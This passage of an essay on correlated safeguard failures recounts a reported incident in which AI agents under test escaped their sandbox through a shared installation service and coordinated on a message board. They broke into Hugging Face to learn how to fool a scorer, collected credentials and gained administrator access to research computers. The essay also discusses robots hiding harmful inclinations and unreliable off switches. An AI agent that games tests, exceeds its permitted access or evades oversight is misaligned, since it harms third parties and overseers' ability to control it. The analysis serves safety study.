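Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about institutions, whose failures could become correlated if they all depend on the same models or infrastructure. A hijacker who finds a flaw in a shared program can also exploit it in every robot that runs the program, as the attacks on Unitree's machines suggested. Shared software also lets a company that finds a fault repair a thousand robots overnight. Sharing is most dangerous when the safeguards run on the same software. If one program controls the robot's movement, maintenance schedule and stop button, a single fault could affect all three.

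### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. On August 26, OpenAI published an account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the AI safety group METR published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wrote its account with a researcher from Redwood Research, also an AI safety group.

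The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can attack software. OpenAI intended each to work alone and offline, but they all used the same internal service to install software, and through it they found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

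The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many of those 198 were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

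No one had built hostility or a survival instinct into these agents. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead, which the first agent treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. We would expect this from the example of the thousand identical robots, although the agents also influenced one another.

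OpenAI says several safeguards were absent or failed. It had not given the agents the protections on its public products, such as classifiers that block dangerous actions, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also was not running its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The remaining safeguard was the barrier between the agents and the internet, which the agents got through using previously unknown flaws.

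People missed warnings as well. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When heavy use by the agents brought down the installation service in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

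These failures shared causes. OpenAI gave its internal tests less protection than its public products, which removed the classifiers and the monitoring at once and left only the barrier. The installation service then connected agents that were supposed to be separate, much as the DC-10's three separate hydraulic systems came together in its tail. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Both findings suggest that the missing safeguards would have helped a great deal, but OpenAI reached these findings after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

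The investigation also had a problem with shared software. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read in six days, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do much of the reading. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist said, "It was very credulous."

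The incident is limited evidence about a robot takeover because it involved no robots, and the agents depended on people to power and repair the computers they ran on. People also stopped the agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on July 19 after a security alert. But by then the agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, and an off switch becomes less reliable when the software it is meant to stop can control the machines around it.

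Before the August reports, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies' claims, wrote that OpenAI had disabled the usual guardrails and that the system was only trying to cheat on a test, not to control the world (Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*). Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* treats the incident as a failure of safeguards in a lightly protected test, rather than a sign that AI agents are about to take over. Both are right that the incident doesn't show an imminent takeover. Marcus also wrote that the system had not developed a goal of its own. That is harder to accept now, because OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

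The evidence about safeguards also comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products' protections work. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and the two agreed that METR would not assess how effective the safeguards were.

### When safeguards help one another

The same incident can also be read as support for the three conditions. The agents' inclination had gone wrong and they had got past the barrier around them, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers, which gave people time to notice and stop them.

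With robots, dependence on humans could give people much more time to find a problem. Suppose a fleet's software has developed a harmful tendency, but the robots will need human mechanics for some years. The chance that the tendency goes undiscovered in that time depends on how good people are at looking for it.

| Chance of noticing in any year | Still unnoticed after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
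|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% |

Ten years of dependence makes discovery of a harmful inclination almost certain if monitoring is good, but if monitoring is poor, the inclination will probably outlast the dependence. A robot that wants to end its dependence also has a reason to hide the inclination until then, so the bottom row may describe the robots that matter most.

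The other safeguards can support one another too. If weakness deters a robot, as Carlsmith suggests, a small flaw in its inclination may never lead to an attack. A robot that lets people switch it off, like the uncertain one in the off-switch game, gives them a chance to correct its other faults. If people always responded to the failure of one safeguard by strengthening the rest in time, the three would never all fail together, even though each failed one time in ten.

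The individual failure rates therefore aren't enough to determine how often the safeguards all fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three could fail together anywhere from never to one time in ten. The figure of 0.001 is correct only if the failures are independent, and with robots they probably aren't.

Whether safeguards fail together depends largely on whether the people who control the remaining ones can see the first failure and act before the machine does. Suppose an engineer discovers that a fleet of robots has begun to ignore orders and phones the depot, where the crew stops charging them. Because the robots depend on people for power, the crew can stop them even though they no longer obey. Now suppose the fleet's own software receives the engineer's warning, schedules the crew and controls the chargers. The crew may never hear about the problem, and the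 robots stay charged.

In OpenAI's case, the warning existed in May but did not reach anyone who understood it and could stop the tests, and about seven weeks passed before the shutdown began. OpenAI says it now has clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also added controls meant to prevent one compromised service from opening a way to the internet by itself, which is close to the principle NASA drew from Flight 232. Eventually it wants software to shut down dangerous activity without human involvement. That would be faster, but safe only if the shutdown software had very little in common with the software it was monitoring.

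Robot owners could look for hidden links between safeguards by assuming that one has failed and testing the others. For example, they could treat the robots' software as hostile and see whether a crew can still cut the power. They could also check whether a single stolen password would open the training system, the maintenance schedule and the stop controller. Separating these systems would be expensive because owners would need different suppliers and more staff. Repairs would also take longer, and most of the time owners would see no benefit.
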